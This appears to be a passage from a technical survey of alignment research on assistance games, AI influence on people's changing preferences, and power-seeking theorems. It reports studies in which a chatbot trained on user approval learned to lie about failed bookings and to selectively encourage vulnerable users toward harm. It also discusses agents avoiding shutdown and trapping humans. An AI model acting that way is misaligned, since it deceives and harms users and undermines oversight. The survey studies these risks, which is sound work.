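The robot uses the human's policy both to predict their actions and to interpret them. If that policy changes, the robot will mispredict what the human does and draw the wrong conclusions about what they want. Suppose a robot assumes that a person picks their preferred of two options 90% of the time, but the person is still choosing at random to find out which they like. In about a third of cases, ten random choices will split at least seven to three. If they split exactly seven to three, the robot will consider one preference 9⁴, or 6,561, times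 as likely as the other, although the choices contain no evidence about which option the person prefers.

### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows θ. The human faces a bandit problem without knowing the average reward of each option, or arm. In each round the human suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another one, and the human sees the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions and the arms it pulls.

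If the human already knew the best arm and suggested it more often than any other, the robot could keep its total expected regret below a fixed limit by pulling the most frequently suggested arm. For example, if the human suggests the better of two arms 60% of the time and the arms differ by 1 in value, Chan and colleagues' bound is about 50, however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit, where nobody knows the best arm at the start, regret has to keep growing.

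The same robot can fail with a human who is learning. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.5, while a new arm gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The human starts with the new arm and always suggests whichever arm has done better so far. If the first reward is 0, the human switches to the known arm. The robot settles ties by following the latest suggestion, so it switches too, and neither tries the new arm again. This happens in a fifth of runs and lowers the expected reward by 0.3 in every later round. The robot treats each repeated suggestion as further evidence, although all the suggestions result from the same unlucky reward.

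A robot can avoid this by exploring for the human. It pulls every arm infinitely often, but at an ever lower rate, and otherwise pulls the arm that the human has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret then shrinks to zero if the human more often suggests the arm with the best results so far than any other arm. The best policies they found first explored for the human, then observed what the human chose, and then exploited that information.

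People who learn badly alone can be easy to assist. A "win-stay, lose-shift" player repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches after a 0. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, this player chooses the better arm in only about 71% of rounds. But a robot that knows the rule can infer the last reward from each arm the player suggests, so it can do as well as the best possible bandit algorithm.

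The human's suggestions change as the human learns, but this robot still works only if the rule that produces them stays fixed. If the human later began to repeat an arm out of habit, the robot would record wins that never happened. Adding a neighbour's memory to the state also works only if the neighbour's rule stays fixed.

Experiments with people also suggest that a partner can affect how well a person learns. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that people could do much better when paired with an agent that performed slightly better than they did, but much worse when paired with one that performed only as well as they did.

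### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who both learn how to work together. In each round, the human sees their current preference θₜ and acts. The assistant sees this action but not θₜ, and responds. Both then see their shared reward, a number between 0 and 1. Preferences may change in any way from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the changes are exogenous drift.

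They measure success by α-assistance regret:

α · max Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − (total reward earned)

The maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies, where π_H gives the human's action for each preference and π_A gives the assistant's response to each human action. A factor α below 1 lowers the benchmark. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, where e here is the mathematical constant (about 2.718). If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, their guarantee is about 0.57 per round in the long run.

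No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible result unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose a human has only three signals for ten possible wishes. The assistant can give only one response to each signal, so the pair must find three responses that together satisfy as many wishes as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which improving on 1 − 1/e is NP-hard.

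The two players can achieve regret of order T^(3/4) against this benchmark, up to logarithmic factors. The human works out a joint plan from the preferences seen so far and changes it only about √T times. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and must adapt after each change of plan. An assistant that follows p changes incurs regret of order √(pT), which is T^(3/4) when p = √T. If the two agree beforehand on a code in which a series of human actions signals the assistant's next policy, the assistant can switch without relearning, and regret falls to order √T.

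If each agent has four actions and constant factors are ignored, the first bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 30 billion rounds, and the second after about 25 million. A more basic limitation is that the human must follow the paper's own algorithm, so the theorem shows how two cooperating programs could learn but can't be used to predict how an ordinary person would behave.

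The guarantee also fails if preferences can respond to past play. Suppose there are three possible preferences and two human signals, and the pair earns 1 only if the assistant identifies the preference. Someone who has seen the history but not the players' next random choices can always choose a preference that the pair will identify at most half the time. But at least one preference comes up in no more than a third of the rounds, so a fixed pair of policies that ignored it would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The regret is therefore at least T/6, whatever the players do.

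This is a worst case in which preferences change in ways that make the assistant perform as badly as possible, and real preferences may not change like that. Assistance regret would also be a questionable measure here because, like external regret, it holds the other side's behaviour fixed, so it doesn't account for how different assistance might have led to different preferences.

### AssistanceZero and its models of people

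*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the fixed-human approach to a much larger problem. In a version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a human build a house but cannot see the human's plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The pair's reward rises by 1 for each correct change to a block and falls by 1 for each incorrect one.

With a fixed model of the human, PPO produced assistants that built at most about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO did poorly because it had to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards. AssistanceZero separates these tasks by using a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next actions, and a search procedure to choose actions based on those predictions. Its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's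 building actions from about 200 to 158.

The result depends on the human model, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two learned to maximize reward. Three imitated five people who were recorded building 18 houses, half of them with a skilled human assistant. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning. The table compares four of the models with real people. Lower prediction error means the model better predicted what people did when they had an assistant.

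| Human model | House built alone after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 79% | 99% | 100% | 12.24 |
| **AlphaZero** | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6.52 |
| **Imitation** | 9% | 41% | 71% | 1.99 |
| **piKL** | 26% | 75% | 91% | 2.20 |
| **Real people** | 25% | 80% | 95% | – |

The reward-maximizing models built far too fast and predicted people badly. Imitation predicted people best but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL, which came close on both measures. They also found that imitation models predicted people better when they used the history of play rather than only the current state, although the formal definition assumes a human policy without memory.

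In a study, real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human assistant. With AssistanceZero's help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. The assistant also learned from corrections, so if a player broke one misplaced block, it would remove others like it.

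Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions in random order. The random order kept practice from favouring any one condition, but participants had only one house to get used to each assistant. The study therefore shows that a fixed human model can work well with real people for a short time, but not whether it would still fit after weeks of use, when players might have learned to leave certain jobs to the assistant.

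### When the robot reads actions as signals

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot that assumes a person acts as if alone can leave that person with no way to correct it. In the paper's example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the human first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The pair receives a reward of 1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one.

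Someone building A alone would place their block at the side, while someone building B alone could start with either placement. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, then after seeing a block at the side it updates this to

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the result is one third, so the robot still expects B and puts its own block on top. If the human starts with the top instead, the robot is certain that they want B. So whenever b is below one third, a human who wants A gets B whatever they do, and assuming a more rational human does not help.

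In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot interprets actions as deliberate signals. It assumes that the human anticipates how the simpler robot would respond. A human who wants B starts with the top, because that would leave the simpler robot in no doubt. A human who wants A starts at the side. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, whatever its prior. In games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward, this single round of reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies. The proof assumes a human who always chooses the better action, however small the advantage.

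Critics argue that this approach depends too heavily on people signalling, and a calculation with b = 0.2 supports them. If the human signals, the new robot earns the pair 2 every time, while the simpler robot averages 1.6. But if the human acts as though they were alone, they start at the side in half of the cases where they want B, and the new robot misreads them. The new robot then averages 1.2, while the simpler robot still averages 1.6. The new robot is therefore better only if the human signals more than half of the time.

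Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. This matters when the human can learn. If the simpler robot has a low prior for A, no amount of practice would help someone get A. With the new robot, after a few misunderstandings, a person who wants B can learn to start with the top, and from then on can get either shape.

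## Influence on people who change

An assistance game lets people change how they act, but θ, which describes what they want, either stays fixed or drifts for reasons unrelated to the assistant. An assistant that someone uses every day may change what that person wants as well as how they act. In the cases discussed so far, other agents' reactions change what an action leads to. A person whose wants change also judges the same result differently.

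### Dynamic-reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an agent's influence on a changing person with a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). The person's cognitive state, θ, is anything that affects how they judge the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which can evaluate any step, including steps taken while the person was in a different cognitive state.

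In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob rate the system's actions as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob** | 10 | −100 |
| **Influenced Bob** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and uses the system for ten steps. If Bob rates each step as it happens, always showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. If the original Bob rates every step, the same policy totals −1,000. Doing nothing totals 100 either way. No policy is therefore best for both versions of Bob, a problem Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

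Adding θ to the state makes the transition probabilities stationary again, just as adding a neighbour's memory does, but designers must still decide which version of Bob should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have decided, they can always convert the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP, if necessary by adding the whole history to the state. The theorems about MDPs then apply, but a policy is optimal only by the standard the designers chose.

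### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards. The third column of the table gives the best policy when Bob starts in his natural state and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | Who judges each step | What the agent does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person as they are at that step | Shows the theories | Rewards making people easier to please |
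| **Final reward** | The person as they are at the end | Shows the theories | Ignores objections that the person has since lost |
| **Initial reward** | The person as they were at the start | Does nothing | Can lock in old preferences |
| **Natural shifts reward** | The person as they would have been by then without the agent | Does nothing | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that path |
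| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person at that step, but the agent must not alter how they change | Does nothing | Can rule out almost any useful action |
| **Myopic reward** | The person now, for the next step only | Does nothing | Ignores all later harm |
| **Privileged reward** | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Designers must decide which version is right |
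| **ParetoUD** | Every version the person could become | Does nothing | One dissenting version can block an action |

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then picks an acceptable policy for which no other acceptable policy is better for one version without being worse for another.

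Real-time and initial reward tend to fail in opposite cases. An agent that maximizes real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while one that maximizes initial reward protects him from this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will not pursue it on his own and would hate the life. The real-time agent leaves him alone. The initial-reward agent pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates every step at −10. Initial reward also fails Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences. The agent then keeps showing him the theories, and would try to convert him back if he recovered.

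Designers often choose one of these objectives without realizing it. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time comes closest to using real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training chatbots, comes closest to using final reward, because people compare finished answers after those answers have already affected them.

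Even if Bob's ratings are accurate, they show that he is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if ratings by different versions of him are on the same scale and can be added up. A defender of real-time reward would have to assume this. Adding the ratings up also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could block the change by rating it at −10,000, and influenced Bob could reverse that by raising his own rating, and neither would have a clear point at which to stop.

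### Better models and the incentive to steer

An agent that assumes Bob will never change compares a reward of 10 for doing nothing with −100 for influencing him, and does nothing. An agent that maximizes real-time reward and correctly predicts how he changes finds that influencing him eventually earns more, despite the initial loss. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and influencing him earns 0, but over three steps the totals are 30 and 100. The more accurate model therefore leads to the worse outcome for the original Bob. A reinforcement learner with a long enough horizon can discover the same policy by trial and error, without an explicit model.

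Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once and cannot change back. If the agent can earn a higher average real-time reward after the change than it could without the change, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

An agent that assumes Bob is fixed can still change him by accident. Suppose it shows him one conspiracy theory as an experiment, and he then rates further theories at 100 and their absence at −100. If the agent assumes these new ratings are permanent, it will keep showing him theories. Both "always show" and "never show" are performatively stable, so an agent that never planned to influence Bob can end up doing so indefinitely. Judged by real-time ratings, the performatively optimal policy is "always show", and a learning-aware agent would also try to steer him toward that outcome.

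A short planning horizon does not reliably prevent harmful influence either. Clickbait earns more clicks now but makes readers trust the recommendations less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can protect readers from clickbait, but it also gives the system a reason to influence Bob.

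### Incentives that training can hide or restore

Whether an agent acts on an incentive to change people also depends on how it was trained. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Snow on the roads changes the data of a crash-prediction system, but this is exogenous drift because the system did not cause the snow. If drivers crash less because the system warns them, the shift is auto-induced and beneficial.

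An algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift if doing so would improve its measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training. To test when incentives stay hidden, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
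| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. The learners had a discount factor of zero, so their designers meant them to ignore the next step and defect. Cooperating is undesirable in this test because it represents giving up reward now to change the situation the learner will face later, as a news site might by reshaping its readers' interests.

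Learners trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. They kept the reward function and discount factor the same. Many populations learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacement. A learner that has been cooperating tends to earn about 0, while one that has been defecting earns about −0.5, so the replacement step favours cooperators.

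Population-based training had the same effect on programs that only made predictions. A program could make one number easier to predict in the next step by predicting another number less accurately, and programs in large populations often learned to do this.

Plain Q-learning sometimes restored the incentive too. With a discount factor of zero and no population, three of five runs kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues explain that cooperation mostly followed earlier cooperation and defection mostly followed earlier defection, so the learner's value estimates for the two actions stayed close together. Setting the discount factor to zero is therefore not enough to make a learner myopic.

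A proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next instead of itself. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most cases, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where showing a topic increased readers' interest in it and satisfied readers visited more often. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained this way caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a recommender must be fairly capable to exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that any recommender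 would change its readers, so the results do not show how large the effect would be on a real site.

They also distinguish having no incentive to change people from having an incentive to keep them the same. An agent that maximizes initial reward might stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments, but an agent with no incentive to keep them the same would not.

### Experiments with adaptive machines

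In experiments with people, a machine's learning rule has determined which equilibrium the two reached. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had participants move a cursor to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position h and on a number m that the machine chose and the participants could not see. The person and the machine had different costs to minimize:

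c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm

Each of the three experiments had 20 participants. The table gives the outcome that theory predicts for each learning rule and the costs calculated from the two formulas.

| What the machine does | Predicted outcome (h, m) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps m fixed at its equilibrium value** | Ordinary equilibrium (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
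| **Adjusts m quickly to the person's action** | The person leads (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| **Estimates how the person responds to m, and plans for it** | Each correctly predicts the other's response (0.28, 0.37) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| **Adjusts its rule for responding to the person** | The machine's ideal outcome (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, Chasnov and colleagues varied how quickly the machine adjusted m. At the slowest setting, people's actions matched the ordinary equilibrium, and at the fastest, they matched the outcome in which the person leads. A very fast machine sets m equal to h almost immediately, so the person effectively chooses both numbers. In the second experiment, the way people responded to the machine shifted significantly towards the predicted outcome, but their actions did not.

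In the third experiment, the most worrying one, the machine used the rule m = Lh and adjusted only the slope L. Substituting this rule into the person's cost gives a function of h alone, with a linear term of (2/15 − 22L/75)h. At L = 5/11 this term is zero, so the person's best choice is h = 0, which is the machine's target. The machine could find such a slope without knowing the person's cost function. It tried two slightly different slopes in successive trials, compared its own costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them. After ten rounds, its cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, although its slope had not fully reached the predicted value. Participants responded sensibly to the bar throughout, and the machine used those responses to steer them.

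In a follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), faster adaptation by the machine again moved people from the ordinary equilibrium to the outcome where the person leads. When people could see how their cost varied across possible actions, play stayed closer to the ordinary equilibrium at the slower adaptation rates. People can also adjust to a machine quickly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, which tested ten participants on a physical tracking task, person and controller settled into stable strategies, and the controller's estimate of the person's goals levelled off within about 15 seconds.

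These experiments show machines changing people's actions but not their goals, which the instructions fixed. The experiments were also short (10 to 14 minutes in Chasnov and colleagues' case), and each participant controlled only a single number. A participant who worked out what the machine was doing might have held out for a better outcome, but Chasnov and colleagues did not see such escalating strategic reasoning.

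### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models can learn to exploit the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, to get positive feedback from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users and the other model rated its replies. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

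The chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of travelling. When users wanted to take drugs or commit violence and would reward encouragement, it encouraged them. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks, because those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings.

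A chatbot can also restrict this behaviour to the users it works on. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. If the chatbot had treated everyone the same way, it would have lost approval from one group or the other. It learned to use the users' descriptions to tell the groups apart, encouraging the vulnerable users and giving the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training.

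Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

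These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot did not need a long horizon to learn to manipulate users. Training over as many as ten exchanges was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. The larger limitation is that the users were simulated. They followed fixed rules and could not learn to distrust the chatbot from one conversation to the next. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses the users already had. The advice task, which Williams and colleagues concede was unrealistic, was the only one in which it gained by changing what users did next.

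### Changes in people over several weeks

Studies with people suggest that chatbots can change preferences, though the measured effects are modest. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 participants were assigned to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters such as relationships and habits. People usually prefer to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The difference was small (0.19 standard deviations), but it appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The flattering chatbot's appeal came more from making people feel understood than from making them more certain of their views.

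*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it. Its laboratory studies could not show how long the shift lasts, because participants stated their preference right after a single conversation.

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, only the chatbot learned. In the three-week study, the users could change, but the researchers had set the chatbot's manner in advance. Neither study shows what happens when a chatbot keeps learning from people whose preferences it is changing.

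### Influence that people want

Some systems are meant to change people. A tutor or therapist that left people exactly as they were would have failed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that societies deliberately shape preferences through moral education and public-health campaigns against smoking. They argue that designers should govern how AI systems change people instead of trying to prevent all change.

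People can also learn lasting strategies from machines. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, some participants learned a task from machine players and then passed on what they had learned to later participants. In the first generation, the odds that a person's move matched the machine's were about three times as high as in groups with no machine. By the fourth generation, they were still almost twice as high. The groups with machine players also earned more. *Constructive Alignment* would count such learning as a change in goals as well as skills, since people often discover what they want by finding out what they can do.

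Designers may influence people to make them easier for an algorithm to model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to bring the preferences people express closer to the model that a training method assumes. This could make the learned reward function more accurate, but it reverses the usual practice of fitting the model to people.

Mathematics alone cannot distinguish wanted influence from unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is tired while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she rates them at 100 and −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's in the recommender example, so any objective that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana the same way. Yet many people would want the trainer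 to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

ParetoUD permits teaching only if every version of the student approves, which rules out much of ordinary schooling. Suppose a new student rates free time at 10, and the educated student prefers lessons. The tutor may teach if the new student rates the lesson at 12, but not if the new student rates it at 9, however grateful the student would be later.

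Kanwal and Tran propose other tests, including whether people endorse the change on reflection and whether they are safe from manipulation. These are sensible aims, but endorsement cannot be enough by itself, because influenced Bob endorses his new beliefs. Judging whether he was manipulated requires knowing how he changed, which his ratings before and after do not show.

It would be useful to model people's preferences about being influenced, which DR-MDPs can express only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions assign values to changes from one cognitive state to another. Designers could then distinguish Diana, who hired a trainer to push her, from Bob, who never asked anyone to change his beliefs. But people can also change their minds about how they want to be influenced. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any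 future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant then has to overrule one of her two explicit requests.

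## Power-seeking theorems when others react

An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess would both do better with more computing time, and neither can do anything after someone has switched it off. Researchers call aims such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown convergent instrumental goals, because they help with almost any other goal. Many worry that capable AI systems will seek power for this reason, whatever their designers intended. The best-known theorem on the subject is about the number of options an agent has in a Markov decision process (MDP), where the rules of the environment never change.

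### Counting options in a fixed environment

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes each policy by its visit distribution f, the expected discounted number of times the agent visits each state. If r(s) is the reward for being in state s, the policy's value is Σₛ f(s) r(s). The agent's options in a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there.

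The power of a state is the value of the best option, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay forever or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such draws.

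The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of those after action a′, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every option after a′ into an option after a. Take any reward function and all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. At least as many arrangements favour a as favour a′. This is because swapping the rewards of the paired states turns every arrangement that favours a′ into one that favours a. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so the arrangements favouring a′ cannot outnumber those favouring a.

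A related result covers agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Designers usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, while an agent that keeps running can often choose among many states to stay in. Avoiding shutdown is then optimal under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

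In a small example, an agent chooses between two moves. One leads to a single end state, and the other leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three other end states. Only the reward in the end state counts, and all four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the second move is optimal with probability 3/4.

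The proof assumes fixed rules when it swaps the rewards but leaves the visit distributions unchanged. This is legitimate if the other agents follow fixed policies, because their behaviour is then part of the induced MDP, to which the theorem applies.

### When others close options

Suppose people respond to the second move by closing two of the three end states, whatever the agent wants. Each move now leads to one end state, so the second move is optimal for only half of the reward draws. The table shows how this affects the agent when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1.

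| | How often the agent takes the second move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing closes** | 3/4 | 0.80 |
| **Two states close, and the agent expects it** | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| **Two states close, and the agent does not expect it** | 3/4 | 0.60 |

An agent that wrongly assumes the rules are fixed still heads for the junction three times out of four. The original count therefore predicts the agent's behaviour correctly but overstates what the agent gains.

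If people always close the same two states, their response is a fixed rule. The theorem then holds on the smaller graph, and the only mistake was to count options on the larger one. If people learn what the agent wants and respond to that, the visit distributions depend on the rewards, and the proof fails because swapping rewards also changes which states are open. For example, if people close the two end states behind the junction that the agent values most, the second move is optimal only when the end state not behind the junction is the worst of the four, which happens in 1/4 of draws. If people close the two it values least, the second move is still optimal in 3/4 of draws.

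Even slight interference can break the symmetry. Suppose all three end states behind the junction stay open, but in 10% of cases a neighbour diverts the agent from its chosen end state to one of the other two at random. If rewards are drawn uniformly, the second move is still optimal for about 71% of draws. But the result changes for a goal that gives 1 to three of the four end states and 0 to the other. In three of this goal's four arrangements, the 0 lies behind the junction, so the second move earns 0.95 at best while the first earns 1. The move with fewer options is therefore optimal in most arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to meet, and other agents are a likely source of it.

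### When waiting lets rivals in

Rivals can also make taking resources early more valuable. Suppose the agent does not know its rewards yet but will learn them after one step. If it waits at the start, it keeps all four end states open, which is worth 0.8 on average with uniform rewards. Going to the junction immediately leaves three, worth 0.75, so the agent waits. Now suppose rivals will take two of the end states behind the junction unless the agent gets there first. Waiting then leaves only two, worth 0.67, so the agent does better by going immediately.

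Economists have studied the same effect in investment. Standard models treat each firm in isolation and find that a firm unsure of a project's value gains from an "option to wait". Grenadier (2002) modelled firms that choose their investments in equilibrium with one another, and found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting. Competition can also make waiting more valuable when the first firm's mistakes are expensive and later firms can learn from them.

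### A human and a faster learner

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended the definition of power to two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Find the human's best policy in an environment where the AI has not yet learned anything and moves at random.
3. Freeze that policy and find the AI's best response to it.
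4. Let both agents follow these policies, and measure how much future reward each gets from every state.

Repeating this for many pairs of reward functions and averaging gives each agent's power in each state. The AI's power is its power in an induced MDP, because the human's policy stays fixed. The human's power is the reward its old policy gets after the AI has optimized for its own goals. Fixing the human's policy also avoids an ambiguity in the definition of power. If both agents played best responses to each other, their power would depend on which equilibrium they reached, and there may be several.

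The agents moved around small grids. When their reward functions were independent, states that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. On a nine-cell grid, the correlation between their powers was about −0.5. It rose to zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, and to 1 when their rewards were identical.

Harris and Suo then used a maze of 31 cells, again with independent rewards. With a discount factor of 0.1, the human's power was 0.680 when the AI stood in one corridor cell, but 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it had more options. The AI's power hardly depended on where the human was. In a second version, the agents could not occupy the same cell, so each could block the other's way. The table shows the correlation between their powers.

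| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **0.99** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made far-sighted agents more opposed but short-sighted agents slightly less so, because both short-sighted agents lost power when they stood next to each other. The AI had the most power when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9.

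The agents' interests conflicted even in the version where they could pass through each other, because each reward function gave a separate random reward to every combination of the two positions. This gave each agent preferences about where the other stood. If each had cared only about its own position, the AI could not have affected the human in that version, and the correlation would have been zero. The experiments therefore show that agents with independent goals can conflict when their goals concern the same things, but not that independent goals always lead to conflict.

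The human also could not respond to the AI. A person trapped once would probably stay out of the dead end, and might try to block the AI. Harris and Suo justify keeping the human's behavior fixed by assuming that a powerful AI would learn far faster than people do. When a reader objected that this might not hold in the short term, Harris and Suo agreed that their model suits the limiting case better than the transition to it.

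### Power in decision trees

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replaces the MDP with a decision tree, in which the agent's choices alternate with chance events until a final outcome. Each chance event has fixed probabilities, but this is less restrictive than the fixed rules of an MDP. Only one path leads to each point in a tree, so the probabilities there can depend on everything the agent has done so far. A tree can therefore include people who learn from the agent's actions. It cannot include people who respond to goals the agent has not yet acted on, unless each goal has its own tree.

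In this framework, a position gives an agent more power if it makes a larger set of lotteries available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goals except that it does not value all outcomes equally. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk to get there.

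Real choices rarely have this form, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such an agent will tend to choose. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

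| Agent's goal | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| **Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0** | 1 | 0.83 |
| **One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0** | 0.33 | 0.5 |

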